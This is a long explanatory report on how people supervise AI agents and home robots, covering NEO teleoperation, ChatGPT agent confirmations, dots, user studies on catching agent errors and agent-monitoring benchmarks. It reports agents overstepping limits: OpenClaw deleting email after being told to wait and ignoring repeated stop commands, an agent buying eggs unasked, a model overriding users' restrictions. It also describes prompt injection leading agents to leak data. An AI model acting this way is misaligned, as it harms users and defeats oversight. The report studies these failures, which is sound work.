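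Other makers use remote operators too. The Swiss company Embodied AI (2026) sells a factory humanoid that starts every job under an operator's control and typically learns to do it alone within a month, after which the operator stays available for anything new. The company reports that its two-armed factory system reached 98% reliability at handling cables, while 1X publishes no comparable figure. But a factory robot can practise one job for a month, whereas a home robot has to handle objects, such as cups, whose positions change from day to day.

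Some humanoids can already do longer household tasks alone, at least in demonstrations. The German maker NEURA Robotics (2026) announced an eleven-minute laundry task, "fully autonomous from start to finish", for a conference in Berlin in October. Videos often leave it unclear whether a robot is acting by itself. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) looked at ten makers' videos and found that only three, all from the American company Figure, came with a full statement that it was. Five gave no indication either way. 1X's own post of its NEO launch video on X drew 69 million impressions, and its text included no such indication.

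### Handing over a wet glass

When NEO launched, TechRadar found it unclear what would happen if the robot got stuck, fell or knocked something over. When any robot of this kind fails, it must detect the problem, reach a stable posture, call for help, pass on the context, let the operator act and then take back control. Suppose NEO is loading a dishwasher alone at 9:30 in the morning, with a wet glass in its right hand, when the upper rack jams.

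The robot may not detect that anything is wrong. 1X found that its model's planning videos could be too optimistic, showing the hand succeeding when in reality it reached too far or not far enough. A robot that followed such a plan could push the glass against the jammed rack until the glass broke. Touch sensors help with this, but they won't detect that the robot is putting dirty glasses in among clean ones. Attempts based on visibly bad videos almost never succeeded, so a robot that recognised a bad video could ask for help before touching anything.

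After detecting the jam, NEO can't simply switch off its motors as a vacuum can, because a two-legged robot may fall over. SlashGear describes a Tesla robot that collapsed on camera after its operator apparently disconnected. NEO should put the glass down, step back from the open door and preferably go to its charger. Its battery lasts four hours, so it could run out of power if it stood by the dishwasher until its owner came home at 5 pm.

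The robot can then get help only if an operator is free and the owner admits them. If the next appointment is at 11 and the owner is in a meeting until noon, the operator can't get in and the dishes stay where they are. The owner could avoid this by giving standing permission for short rescues, limited to ten minutes in the kitchen after the robot reports a fault. But then a stranger could be operating the robot in the kitchen while the owner's teenage son is having breakfast, which appointments are meant to prevent.

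An operator who connects at 11 sees an open dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen and doesn't know what the robot was doing. NEO should therefore pass on a short note, such as "The upper rack has been jammed since 9:30. The glass on the counter is dirty. Six more are in the sink, and the wooden spoons must be washed by hand." A recording of the minute before the jam would help even more, but it would also show the operator the home at a time when the owner hadn't let anyone in.

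Suppose the connection drops after the operator has freed the rack and picked up the glass. If the robot repeats the last command, its arm may keep moving into a cupboard. If it opens its hand, the glass breaks. Freezing with a firm grip works for a glass, but a kettle that is already pouring would keep pouring. It would be safer for the robot to plan how to end each risky movement before starting it, such as by setting the glass upright on the counter, and to carry out that plan without the network.

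NEO's hardware seems suited to this. Segal (2025), in *1X*, a profile for the investment researchers at Contrary Research, writes that Redwood runs entirely on the robot's own computer and so can work where the connection is poor. The World Model ran on a server in January 2026, so a dropped connection would cut off both the operator and any ending that depended on the model. NEO can also connect over both WiFi and 5G, which would help if the home router failed but not if the fault was at 1X.

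Returning control to the software can go wrong even after the operator has fixed the problem. If the software resumes its old plan, it may reach for a glass that the operator has moved. NEO has to look at the kitchen again, and the operator should disconnect only when the robot is standing securely with empty hands. People in the room also need to notice that the ear lights have changed back, because someone who thinks a person is still in control might hold out a hot cup for the robot to take.

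### Moving the supervision to a paid worker

A remote operator is in some ways a better supervisor than the family. The operator is trained and isn't trying to attend a meeting at the same time. Someone directing each movement also has little chance to lose focus, unlike the plant operators Bainbridge described. But the operator doesn't know the household. An operator in a California office wouldn't know, for example, that the chipped blue mug belonged to a grandfather and must not go in the dishwasher.

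The number of operators needed rises in proportion to the number of times the robot fails. The following table assumes that a session lasts half an hour, an operator costs $25 an hour, and each operator spends 30 hours a week in a headset. 1X has published none of these numbers.

| Sessions per robot | Operator time per robot per month | Labour cost per robot per month | Operators for 10,000 robots |
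|---|---|---|---|
| One a week | 2.2 hours | $54 | 167 |
| Three a week | 6.5 hours | $163 | 500 |
| One a day | 15.2 hours | $380 | 1,167 |

At one session a day, labour would use up about three quarters of the $499 monthly fee before 1X had paid for the robot. At the speed of the 2025 trial, the operator would fold fifteen shirts in half an hour. Customers who paid $20,000 outright have no monthly fee, according to SlashGear, so each later session costs 1X money and brings in no new income. 1X also plans to have capacity for more than 100,000 robots a year by the end of 2027. Giving that many robots one session a day would take nearly 12,000 operators. *1X Teleoperated Home Robot Service*, by investment researchers at Sacra, describes the early product as a mix of appliance, concierge and remote labour.

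Appointments let 1X spread planned chores over the day, but it can't schedule breakdowns. A faulty software update could stop thousands of robots on the same morning, much as the AWS outage affected Eight Sleep's beds all at once. If NEO's autonomy improves, one operator may be able to look after several robots and step in only when one fails. This would lower the cost per robot, but people are bad at this kind of monitoring, and the operator would take over without having seen what led to the problem.

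### A stranger in the kitchen

Børnich defends remote operation as the way to make NEO autonomous. "If we don’t have your data, we can’t make the product better," he told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025). He called the exchange a social contract that buyers accept. The argument has some merit, because homes vary far more than factories and a robot trained only in a laboratory will keep encountering unfamiliar objects. 1X has also been more open than Tesla. When Tesla's robots served drinks to guests in October 2024, its chief executive, Elon Musk, didn't mention on stage that people were remotely controlling part of what the robots did.

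The contract is less binding than Børnich made it sound. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes the company's assurance that it lets owners opt out of helping to improve NEO and doesn't sell their data or use it to profile them. But opting out doesn't stop the operator from seeing the home during a session. It is also much harder to remove what a model has already learned from recordings than to stop collecting them.

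BGR reports that defenders of these robots say people already give up privacy when they let in a housekeeper or a plumber. A housekeeper can also steal more easily than a remote operator can. But a family can get to know a housekeeper, who doesn't usually film the visit. Recordings can reach people the owner never let in. In 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 photographed the homes of testers who had agreed to the data collection. Gig workers in Venezuela labelled the pictures, and some of them, including one of a woman on the toilet, ended up in closed groups on social media. iRobot and the labelling company said that sharing the pictures had breached their contracts.

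1X's general *Privacy Policy* also allows the company to give information to the authorities in response to lawful requests, and to transfer it if the business is sold. Børnich has acknowledged that a security breach is always possible. Someone who took control of NEO might be able not only to watch the hall, as with a hacked home camera, but also to open the front door, since opening doors is one of the robot's first capabilities.

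Other critics object mainly to what 1X is selling. The technology reviewer Marques Brownlee, quoted by The Jerusalem Post, complains that 1X is taking people's money while promising more than NEO can do today. He also warns that mistakes with medicines or glass could be dangerous. The programmer John Carmack would call such robots remotely guided domestic services until they are truly independent, according to TecnoAndroid's *Neo, il robot domestico, ecco cosa fa davvero*. The Robot Report argues that 1X should accept that description and sell NEO as a way for people to do housework from a distance, with strong privacy protections and clear notice of when an operator is in control.

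Carmack's description fits the robot in the 2025 trial, and buyers can use it to compare the robot with a local cleaner. At $25 an hour, the monthly fee would pay for about 20 hours of work by a cleaner, who could also clean the bathroom.

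## ChatGPT agent: confirmations and compulsory watching

When NEO can't do a chore, 1X supplies a trained worker to take over, whereas OpenAI's first web agents relied on the customer to do so. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, a program that clicked and typed on websites using a browser on the company's own computers. In July, it combined Operator with a research tool to make ChatGPT agent, which was included in the $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription. ChatGPT agent was the first mass-market web agent, and it had rules about when the customer had to approve its actions, take over or watch.

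### How the user stayed involved

Suppose a user asked ChatGPT agent to find last year's boiler report in their email and book this year's service. If a website required a password, the user could take over the browser, type it in and hand control back. The agent could also start the handover, according to *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, a public database of AI agents. Handing over a browser is much easier than giving a remote operator control of NEO while it holds a wet glass, because most web pages don't change while the user finds the details they need.

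OpenAI trained the model to ask the user for approval, which the company calls confirmation, before completing an action that affects the outside world, such as buying something or sending an email. The user could then check the page, correct a mistake or redirect the agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a technical document about the product's risks, gives buying the wrong product as an example of such a mistake.

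OpenAI also trained the model to refuse some tasks. In the company's tests, it refused 97% of disallowed financial tasks, such as gambling, but only 89% of high-stakes ones, such as transfers between accounts. Operator, which ChatGPT agent replaced, had refused 98% of the high-stakes tasks when it ran on o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

Users had to watch the agent on sensitive sites. Once it was logged into an email or bank account, a feature called Watch Mode paused it whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation. This rule applied for the rest of the task. Operator had worked the same way.

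### What 91% recall means

Confirmation recall is the share of actions needing approval for which the agent asks. OpenAI measured 91.0% for ChatGPT agent, compared with 90.8% and 92.1% for the two models that had powered Operator. The company calls the ChatGPT agent figure an underestimate, because the test counted many correct confirmations as failures, but it doesn't give a corrected one.

If a task includes ten such actions and the agent has an independent 91% chance of asking for confirmation before each one, the chance that it asks every time is 0.91¹⁰, or about 39%. The chance that at least one action goes ahead unconfirmed is therefore 61%. If the true recall were 95%, that chance would still be 40%. Real actions are unlikely to be independent, though. An agent that doesn't treat calendar entries as needing approval will probably skip confirmation for all ten, but it may ask every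 time in another task.

Most unconfirmed actions do no harm, because most actions are correct. If one action in a hundred is wrong, and the agent is no more likely to skip confirmation for wrong actions than for correct ones, a ten-action task has about a 0.9% chance of including a wrong action that the user wasn't asked to confirm.

The agent did much better on three critical kinds of action. It asked before 100.0% of financial transactions, 100.0% of changes to permissions, such as who can open a document in cloud storage, and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. These figures matter more than the 91% because mistakes in these actions do much more harm. A user can quickly delete a wrong calendar entry, but if a wrong permission lets a stranger read a folder of medical letters, the user can't undo that.

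Even a small gap in recall matters when the harm is large. If 1% of actions are wrong, and an error costs $2 in an ordinary action and $2,000 in a critical one, then 91% recall for ordinary actions leaves unconfirmed errors that cost an average of 0.18 cents per action. With 99.9% recall for critical actions, the average is 2 cents per action, about eleven times as much.

According to *GPT 5.5*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, general recall had risen to 94% by April 2026 with a newer model, GPT-5.5, and recall for financial transactions and high-stakes messages was close to 100%. At 94%, there is still a 46% chance that at least one of ten independent actions would go unconfirmed. Thezvi worries that the results may not carry over to dangers that nobody thought to test. For example, someone whose agent declines a wedding invitation may consider that a high-stakes message even if OpenAI's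 testers wouldn't.

OpenAI also manually tested ChatGPT agent on eight tasks with a high risk of giving away private data, and it passed all eight. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because an agent that failed nearly a third of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all eight.

### When the model decides whether to ask

A confirmation of this kind depends on the model's judgement. Before each click, the model has to determine whether the click will have consequences that the user hasn't already agreed to. This is easy with a button marked "Place order" and harder with one marked "Continue" that starts a paid subscription after a free month.

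A single misunderstanding can lead an agent both to take the wrong action and to skip asking for confirmation. In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post asked Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for $31, including delivery, without asking. An agent that takes "find" to mean "buy" has no reason to confirm the purchase. The 0.9% in the example above is probably too low, because an agent is more likely to skip confirmation when it has misunderstood the task.

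Strangers can also interfere with the agent's judgement through prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page or email in the hope that an agent will follow them. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on attacks that tried to make it fetch private information and pass it on. It resisted 67% of them in the visual browser, against 75% for Operator running on o3. The tests covered only the model, without OpenAI's other filters, so the complete product should have done better. But an attacker who can make the model send out private information can presumably also make it act as if the user had already confirmed an action.

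More capable models aren't necessarily better at judging what they have permission to do. In *GPT-5.6* (June 2026), thezvi considered OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a substantial improvement on its predecessor but too willing to override users' restrictions. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots* reports that Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, did better in simulated workplaces with the default confirmation policy. By OpenAI's definition, 3% of Astra's outcomes were misaligned, compared with 8% of Sol's. OpenAI made these tests deliberately difficult, so 3% is not an estimate of how often ordinary errands go wrong.

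A maker can put the permission check in software separate from the model, as Meta later did with its agent Muse. The check then stops a purchase whether or not the model classifies it as needing approval.

### The cost of asking too often

Confirmation recall falls when an agent fails to ask a question it should have asked, but not when it asks needless ones, and OpenAI's card gives no figure for those. The simplest way to reach 100% recall is therefore to ask before every click. Two agents with 91% recall could interrupt the user at very different rates; one might ask three questions during a food order and the other thirty.

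OpenAI's best evidence on this problem comes from professional users. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes software developers using Codex, the company's coding agent. Its default mode asked for approval so often that it frustrated people and often made long background jobs impossible. Some switched to a mode with no enforced restrictions, so for them the cautious default led to less oversight than a more relaxed one would have.

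Early reviews of OpenAI's newer consumer agents, called dots, are more favorable. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI’s Dots*, found the requests natural and well paced, and they made him comfortable with gradually giving his dot more access. In Xataka's *Pedir las cosas antes de dormir y encontrarlas hechas al despertar*, a reviewer who used a dot for almost a week reports that it always asked before using private data. But both reviewers are technology journalists who were paying attention and had used their dots for only a few days. The requests Voorhees liked were also mostly for access to a new tool, which an owner grants only once. A parent who has to approve the same grocery order every week for months may find the requests less welcome.

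Each question also holds up the work until the user answers, although the AI Agent Index reports that ChatGPT agent could in some cases carry on without a reply. That is reasonable when the question is which of two similar restaurants to look up first, but not when it is whether to pay a deposit. The agent needed the user's input to check out.

If users catch half of the mistakes that an agent shows them, raising its recall (the share of mistakes it shows them) from 91% to 100% increases the share they block only from 45.5% to 50%. Anthropic later moved towards automated review for its agent Claude, partly because of doubts about how carefully people read confirmation requests.

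### What Watch Mode cost the user

Watch Mode addressed a weakness of confirmations, which work only if the agent asks for them. A model that has misunderstood its task or is following a stranger's hidden instructions may not ask, but a user watching the screen can still stop it. OpenAI listed Watch Mode as a safeguard against prompt injection and against the agent failing to ask when it should.

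The protection used up most of the time the agent was meant to save. Suppose the boiler job takes 20 minutes, and the agent spends the first five comparing repair companies before it opens the user's email. Watch Mode then applies for the remaining 15 minutes, including the booking, so the attention demand is at least 75%. A user who could have done the whole job in ten minutes would have spent less time doing it without the agent.

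The user could avoid most of this by looking up the report and pasting the boiler's model number into the chat. The agent would not need access to the email account, and without that access, hidden instructions on a repair company's website could not make it search the inbox.

People also may not have watched closely. Watch Mode could detect when someone left the conversation or became inactive, but not when someone kept the window open and moved the mouse without paying attention. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on visual attention applied even to motivated people with nothing else to do. OpenAI's card reports how often the agent asked for confirmation but not how often people in Watch Mode noticed a mistake, so the benefit of Watch Mode remains unknown.

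However, compulsory watching had one clear advantage: the agent paused if the user walked away, even if the user hadn't noticed a problem or found the stop control. A half-finished search of an inbox can wait without harm. OpenAI said at launch that it might revisit the rule as its other safeguards improved.

### What OpenAI kept in Atlas and dots

In October 2025 OpenAI built its agent into its own web browser, Atlas. The agent still paused on certain sensitive sites, such as banking sites, to make sure the user was watching. Users could also run it logged out of their accounts, which limited what it could damage or reveal.

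The larger change came on 29 September 2026 with dots, assistants inside ChatGPT that have their own computers in the cloud and keep working between conversations. ChatGPT agent did nothing until a user gave it a task. Isa Fulford, one of its developers, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* that future agents should also do things without being asked, and dots do this. According to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, one tester's dot found that he had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved it.

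| | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Dots, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting work | The user starts every task | The dot can also look for useful work, with read-only access to apps |
| Signing in | The user takes over the browser | The user can approve a saved login |
| Buying | The model asks first | The user approves each purchase |
| Transferring money between accounts | The model should refuse | The user must do it personally |
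| Other important actions | The model asks first | Built-in rules, the user's own rules and an automated check |
| Watching | Compulsory in sensitive accounts | Available at any time |

OpenAI kept the approval requirement for purchases. Its 2 December 2026 announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, says that users review and approve every purchase made through ChatGPT Wallet, a payment service that hides the card details from both the dot and the shop. Wallet also requires a biometric check, according to Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot*, so a dot can't complete a Wallet payment just because it wrongly thinks it has permission. But a dot can also make approved purchases with a card the user has saved on a shop's own website. Tom's Guide therefore recommends a rule against unapproved purchases that also states that a budget is a limit and doesn't authorise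 the dot to buy anything.

The refusal to make bank transfers carries over to dots, ChatGPT agents that work across conversations. Users must transfer money between accounts and change passwords themselves, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI presenta dots, agentes de ChatGPT que trabajan entre conversaciones*. For other actions, users can write Custom Rules that say what a dot may do alone, what needs approval and what it must never do. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists "a separate check before dots act". This automated check compares actions that could affect accounts or share information with the user's instructions and OpenAI's safety requirements, so approval no longer depends only on the model proposing the action.

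Dots no longer seem to require their users to watch them. An owner can open the dot's computer to see what it is doing, but dots are designed to work while their owners sleep, and Xataka's reviewer gave his jobs at bedtime. The December announcement doesn't mention Watch Mode. A dot may still pause for its user on particular sites, but a general rule that it stop whenever the user looks away would defeat its purpose. Safeguards now pause or stop a dot when they detect malicious instructions or behaviour, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching*. Watch Mode stopped the agent when the user was absent, even if nobody had detected a problem, whereas a dot's owner depends on the safeguards to detect one.

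Signing in has changed almost as much. With ChatGPT agent, the user took over the browser to type a password. A dot can ask to use a login from a password manager, and after one approval it stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the browser's cookies, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). With 1Password, the model never sees the password. The account is less well protected, because the dot may stay signed in after it finishes the task. For example, an owner might approve a login on Monday so that the dot can download an electricity bill. The dot may still be signed in on Thursday, when it finds a cheaper tariff. Monday's approval covered the login and nobody has to be watching, so whether the dot asks before switching depends on the rules and the automated check.

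OpenAI says that dots have become less likely to ask for permission they already have. This should reduce approval fatigue, provided that the dot correctly identifies what each permission covers. For example, a user who lets a dot email a plumber about Thursday's appointment hasn't agreed to the plumber's quote for a new boiler.

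## Can users spot an agent's mistakes? The Magentic-UI studies

OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT agent don't cover how often users notice a mistake. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of what users notice with Magentic-UI, Microsoft's experimental web agent. Each study had 12 participants. All of them worked for a large technology firm and had some experience with agents, so someone with less experience, such as a parent checking a grocery order, would probably do no better.

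### How Magentic-UI involves the user

Magentic-UI is open-source research software built on Magentic-One, a five-agent system. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe how the user and the agent plan a task together. The agent lists the steps in ordinary language and starts work only after the user accepts them. A user who knows that only the manufacturer's website sells a certain laptop charger can edit the plan to use that site before the agent spends ten minutes looking elsewhere.

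During the task, the screen shows a text log on the left and the agent's browser on the right. The user can take over the browser at any time, for example to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to block bots), and then let the agent continue. The agent must get approval before an irreversible action such as a payment. Its developers otherwise wanted it to interrupt as little as possible, so during the task it asks the user for help only after its own attempts have failed. At the end it gives an answer, and the user can review the log and open the screenshots of its actions.

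Taking over the browser helps only if the user knows when to do it. Six of the eight people Zhou and colleagues watched said they were still unsure when to check, even with this kind of control in ChatGPT agent.

### Three errands at once

In the first Magentic-UI study, participants ran three tasks at the same time, so they couldn't watch any of them continuously. The agent had to add a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant to the cart, list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the plan, step in, and try again.

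Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, 16 of 31 ended with a wrong result, even though a person was there to help each time. The errors occurred in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations.

In the simplest error, one participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent's log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. Because the log can be wrong about what is in the cart, a confirmation request should show the shop's own cart rather than the agent's summary of it.

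In most of the wrong recipe lists, the agent had seen the heading of the site's appetizer section but hadn't scrolled down to read it. In the aquarium task, it guessed the youth price in six attempts because it couldn't find the real one. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants found out, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be looking at the right moment.

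Most participants said they would like to leave such an agent running and review its work later. But they found the log long and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back to a moment they had missed. Others saw a warning sign but didn't act on it, including one who noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

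Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried three shorter ways of showing what the agent had done. The flowchart showed its main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display explained the answer in a short text, with links to the screenshots that each statement was based on. The specification display listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one that the agent had apparently met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, such as that a museum member would bring no guests, but did not show the order of events.

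Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used these displays to judge finished tasks. Each display came with two wrong answers and one correct answer.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

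The specification did best but took the longest, partly because people went back to the full log more often to see how the agent had reached its answer. The error-finding rates correspond to 9, 12 and 15 catches out of 23. Each display had its own tasks, so the flowchart may have had the harder ones. The times include thinking aloud, so they would be shorter at home.

Participants' preferences were also inconclusive. On average they liked the original Magentic-UI log least, but those who ranked the displays by usefulness for checking an answer put it first because it had the most detail.

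### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

For the last study, the researchers combined the specification with the full log. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. The researchers prepared these links and highlights by hand, so a program generating them might do worse. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary log. Half of the answers were wrong.

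| | Ordinary log | New display | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when missing a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages, divided by how much individual results typically vary and reduced slightly to correct for a small sample. People who caught an error were 41.2 seconds faster with the new display, and their times had a standard deviation of about 61.7 seconds:

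g = −41.2 / 61.7 × 0.97 ≈ −0.65

The minus sign means less time. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

The 95% interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. For time, it includes zero, so the display may not have saved any. For accuracy, it runs from a medium loss to a large gain, so the study found no meaningful improvement but doesn't rule one out. Only the interval for the increase in misplaced confidence excludes zero, and only narrowly. That calculation treats every judgment as independent, but the same few people each made several, so the true uncertainty may be greater.

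A study of 12 people works well for discovering problems. If a problem affects one user in four, there is a 97% chance that at least one participant will run into it. Detecting a small improvement takes far more people. Under standard assumptions, a study would need about 240 participants, each using both displays, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.18.

The published averages also imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the new display because people accepted two correct answers that they had rejected with the ordinary log.

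With the ordinary log, people were more confident when they accepted a correct answer (5.05 on average) than when they accepted a wrong one (3.64). With the new display, the averages were 4.71 for correct answers and 4.82 for wrong ones, so confidence no longer helped to tell them apart. Someone who feels unsure may look again before buying the passes, and the new display seems to have removed that reason to check.

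The 54% catch rate is close to the one in the earlier grocery example, but reviews with the new display averaged 221 seconds, compared with the 30 seconds assumed there. At $20 an hour, each review costs $1.23. If a mistake costs $200 and the user can still undo it, reviewing is worth the cost only when more than about one answer in 88 is wrong. The threshold for the 30-second check was about one in 600.

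### Why a sensible process is persuasive

Participants in the comparison of displays who accepted a wrong answer most often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart of the aquarium task might show the agent opening a ticket page, finding the prices, multiplying them by four visits and subtracting the cost of the passes, as a careful person would. But it wouldn't show that one of the prices was a guess, or that the agent had never ticked the box for Washington residents.

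People also tend to check what is easy to check. In the last study, participants often went over the arithmetic or compared a screenshot with the text beside it, and missed an error elsewhere. If the agent guessed a price and multiplied it by four, repeating the multiplication doesn't test the guess and only makes the answer look more reliable. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks had a similar effect, since the display ticked a requirement whenever the agent's log recorded it as met.

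Programmers can miss an agent's mistakes when tests don't detect them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills short programming tasks and a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the supplied tests didn't detect. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 planted defects. When they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

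In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory tests, but only 35 cases produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in five of those the participant misread it. One program, for example, ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Running the supplied example again did not reveal the error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, likewise found professional developers treating passed tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct.

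A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with an obvious failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. That second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The drop does fit Bainbridge's concern about reliable machines.

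### When the user's idea of "correct" changes

Some questions in the Magentic-UI studies had no single correct answer. The aquarium charges different prices on different days, and of the three participants who noticed this, one wanted the calculation to use the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. One of the three also saw that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes, and decided that five was probably enough. Several people changed the task once they saw what was available, for instance by adding dishes after reading the restaurant's menu.

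The agent settles such questions without telling anyone, and it may choose whichever answer takes the least work. Magentic-UI consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington when it looked up prices for the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists them all on one page, and that they lived elsewhere when it looked up prices for the aquarium, where residents have to tick a box. A family comparing the two would be comparing a resident's price with a visitor's price.

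A more accurate agent wouldn't remove this problem, because only the family knows where it lives and whether it goes out on Saturdays. Participants praised the list of assumptions for this reason. Some wanted to change an assumption and have the agent redo the work, but the test display didn't allow it. The shared plan can't settle everything in advance either, because some choices appear only when the agent reaches the ticket page. Asking about all of them would exhaust the user, so the agent has to ask only about the few that matter.

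### Pointing users to the choices that matter

One approach is to show users only the pages the answer depends on. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 recorded web tasks and found that agents took about 12 steps per task, only 3 of which mattered for checking the answer. Their program, also called HANSEL, picks out the important pages and reopens them with the agent's search terms and filters still in place. The user can then see, for example, that the agent looked for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit, and correct the search right there.

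Fourteen people at a university tested HANSEL against a display with links to the pages the agent had visited. When they ended up with the correct answer, they took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 with the links. Their confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7 with HANSEL. But when the agent's answer was wrong, they corrected it in 68% of cases with HANSEL and 61% without, a difference of only two answers out of 28. The pattern was much the same in the last Magentic-UI study.

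Another approach is to have a second AI model read the log and flag decisions for the user to check. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a test of this called AgentMonBench. It covers only software development and has three parts with 100 examples each. In one part, the model must find behaviour that the instructions left open. In another, it must find code that passes the existing tests but does something other than what the instructions describe.

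The remaining part is closest to supervising a consumer agent. It uses real conversations between programmers and coding agents, cut off just before the user objected to a decision the agent had made. The model has to identify that decision from the log alone. In one example, an agent cleaning up after a session was about to delete data the user wanted to keep.

Eight models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1 at describing the right decision, with half marks for partly correct answers. Sun and colleagues also tried sorting the log first, so that each request appeared with the actions and replies that followed it. This raised the scores of seven of the eight models, but the best was still only 0.52. When the researchers examined three models' failures on these conversations, the relevant events had been in the model's input every time, so lack of information wasn't the main obstacle. Most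 of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off, and the others with it set low, so a maker willing to spend more on computing might get better results.

A monitor also has to avoid false alarms. Sun and colleagues gave three models 50 conversations that contained a decision worth raising and 50 that didn't. The following table applies their results with sorted logs to 1,000 tasks, assuming that 50 contain such a decision.

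| Model | Tasks rightly flagged, out of 50 | False alarms, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 47 | 798 |
| Kimi K3 | 29 | 285 |
| GLM-5.3 | 27 | 152 |

GPT-5.6 Luna would miss almost nothing, but it would raise an alert on 845 of the 1,000 tasks, so the user might as well check every task. GLM-5.3 would send 179 alerts, about one in seven of them justified, and would miss 23 tasks that needed attention. With either model, the user would soon have reason to ignore the alerts.

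The benchmark measures whether models find the decisions. It doesn't test whether users then make better ones, but Sun and colleagues give a few examples of how they could. They built their method into OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and ran it on five research tasks adapted from real problems. Codex raised the key issue with the user in all five tasks with the method and in none without it. In one task, Codex had to choose the best settings for a program without knowing which of two measures of quality mattered more, so it asked the user, who picked one. Five chosen cases, each run once, can't show how often this would succeed. But a question like that would have helped in the aquarium task, where the agent needed to know whether the family lived in Washington and which days they would visit.

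## The OpenClaw inbox deletion and the stop command that failed

Noticing an agent's mistake helps only if the user can stop the agent. In February 2026, Summer Yue watched an agent clear out her personal inbox and could not stop it from her phone. Yue is the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend, so few users could have been better prepared.

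The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. Yue ran it on a Mac mini. She had tried it for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, where it worked well. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, it was archiving old email from some other accounts when she asked it to look at her real inbox too. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

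The agent started deleting anyway. The screenshots Willison (2026) describes on his blog show a command to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The deletions continued until she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes.

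### How much email Yue lost

Accounts of the damage differ. Gizmodo reported that OpenClaw deleted the entire inbox. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated database entry, says the agent deleted hundreds of emails and calls this data loss. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails.

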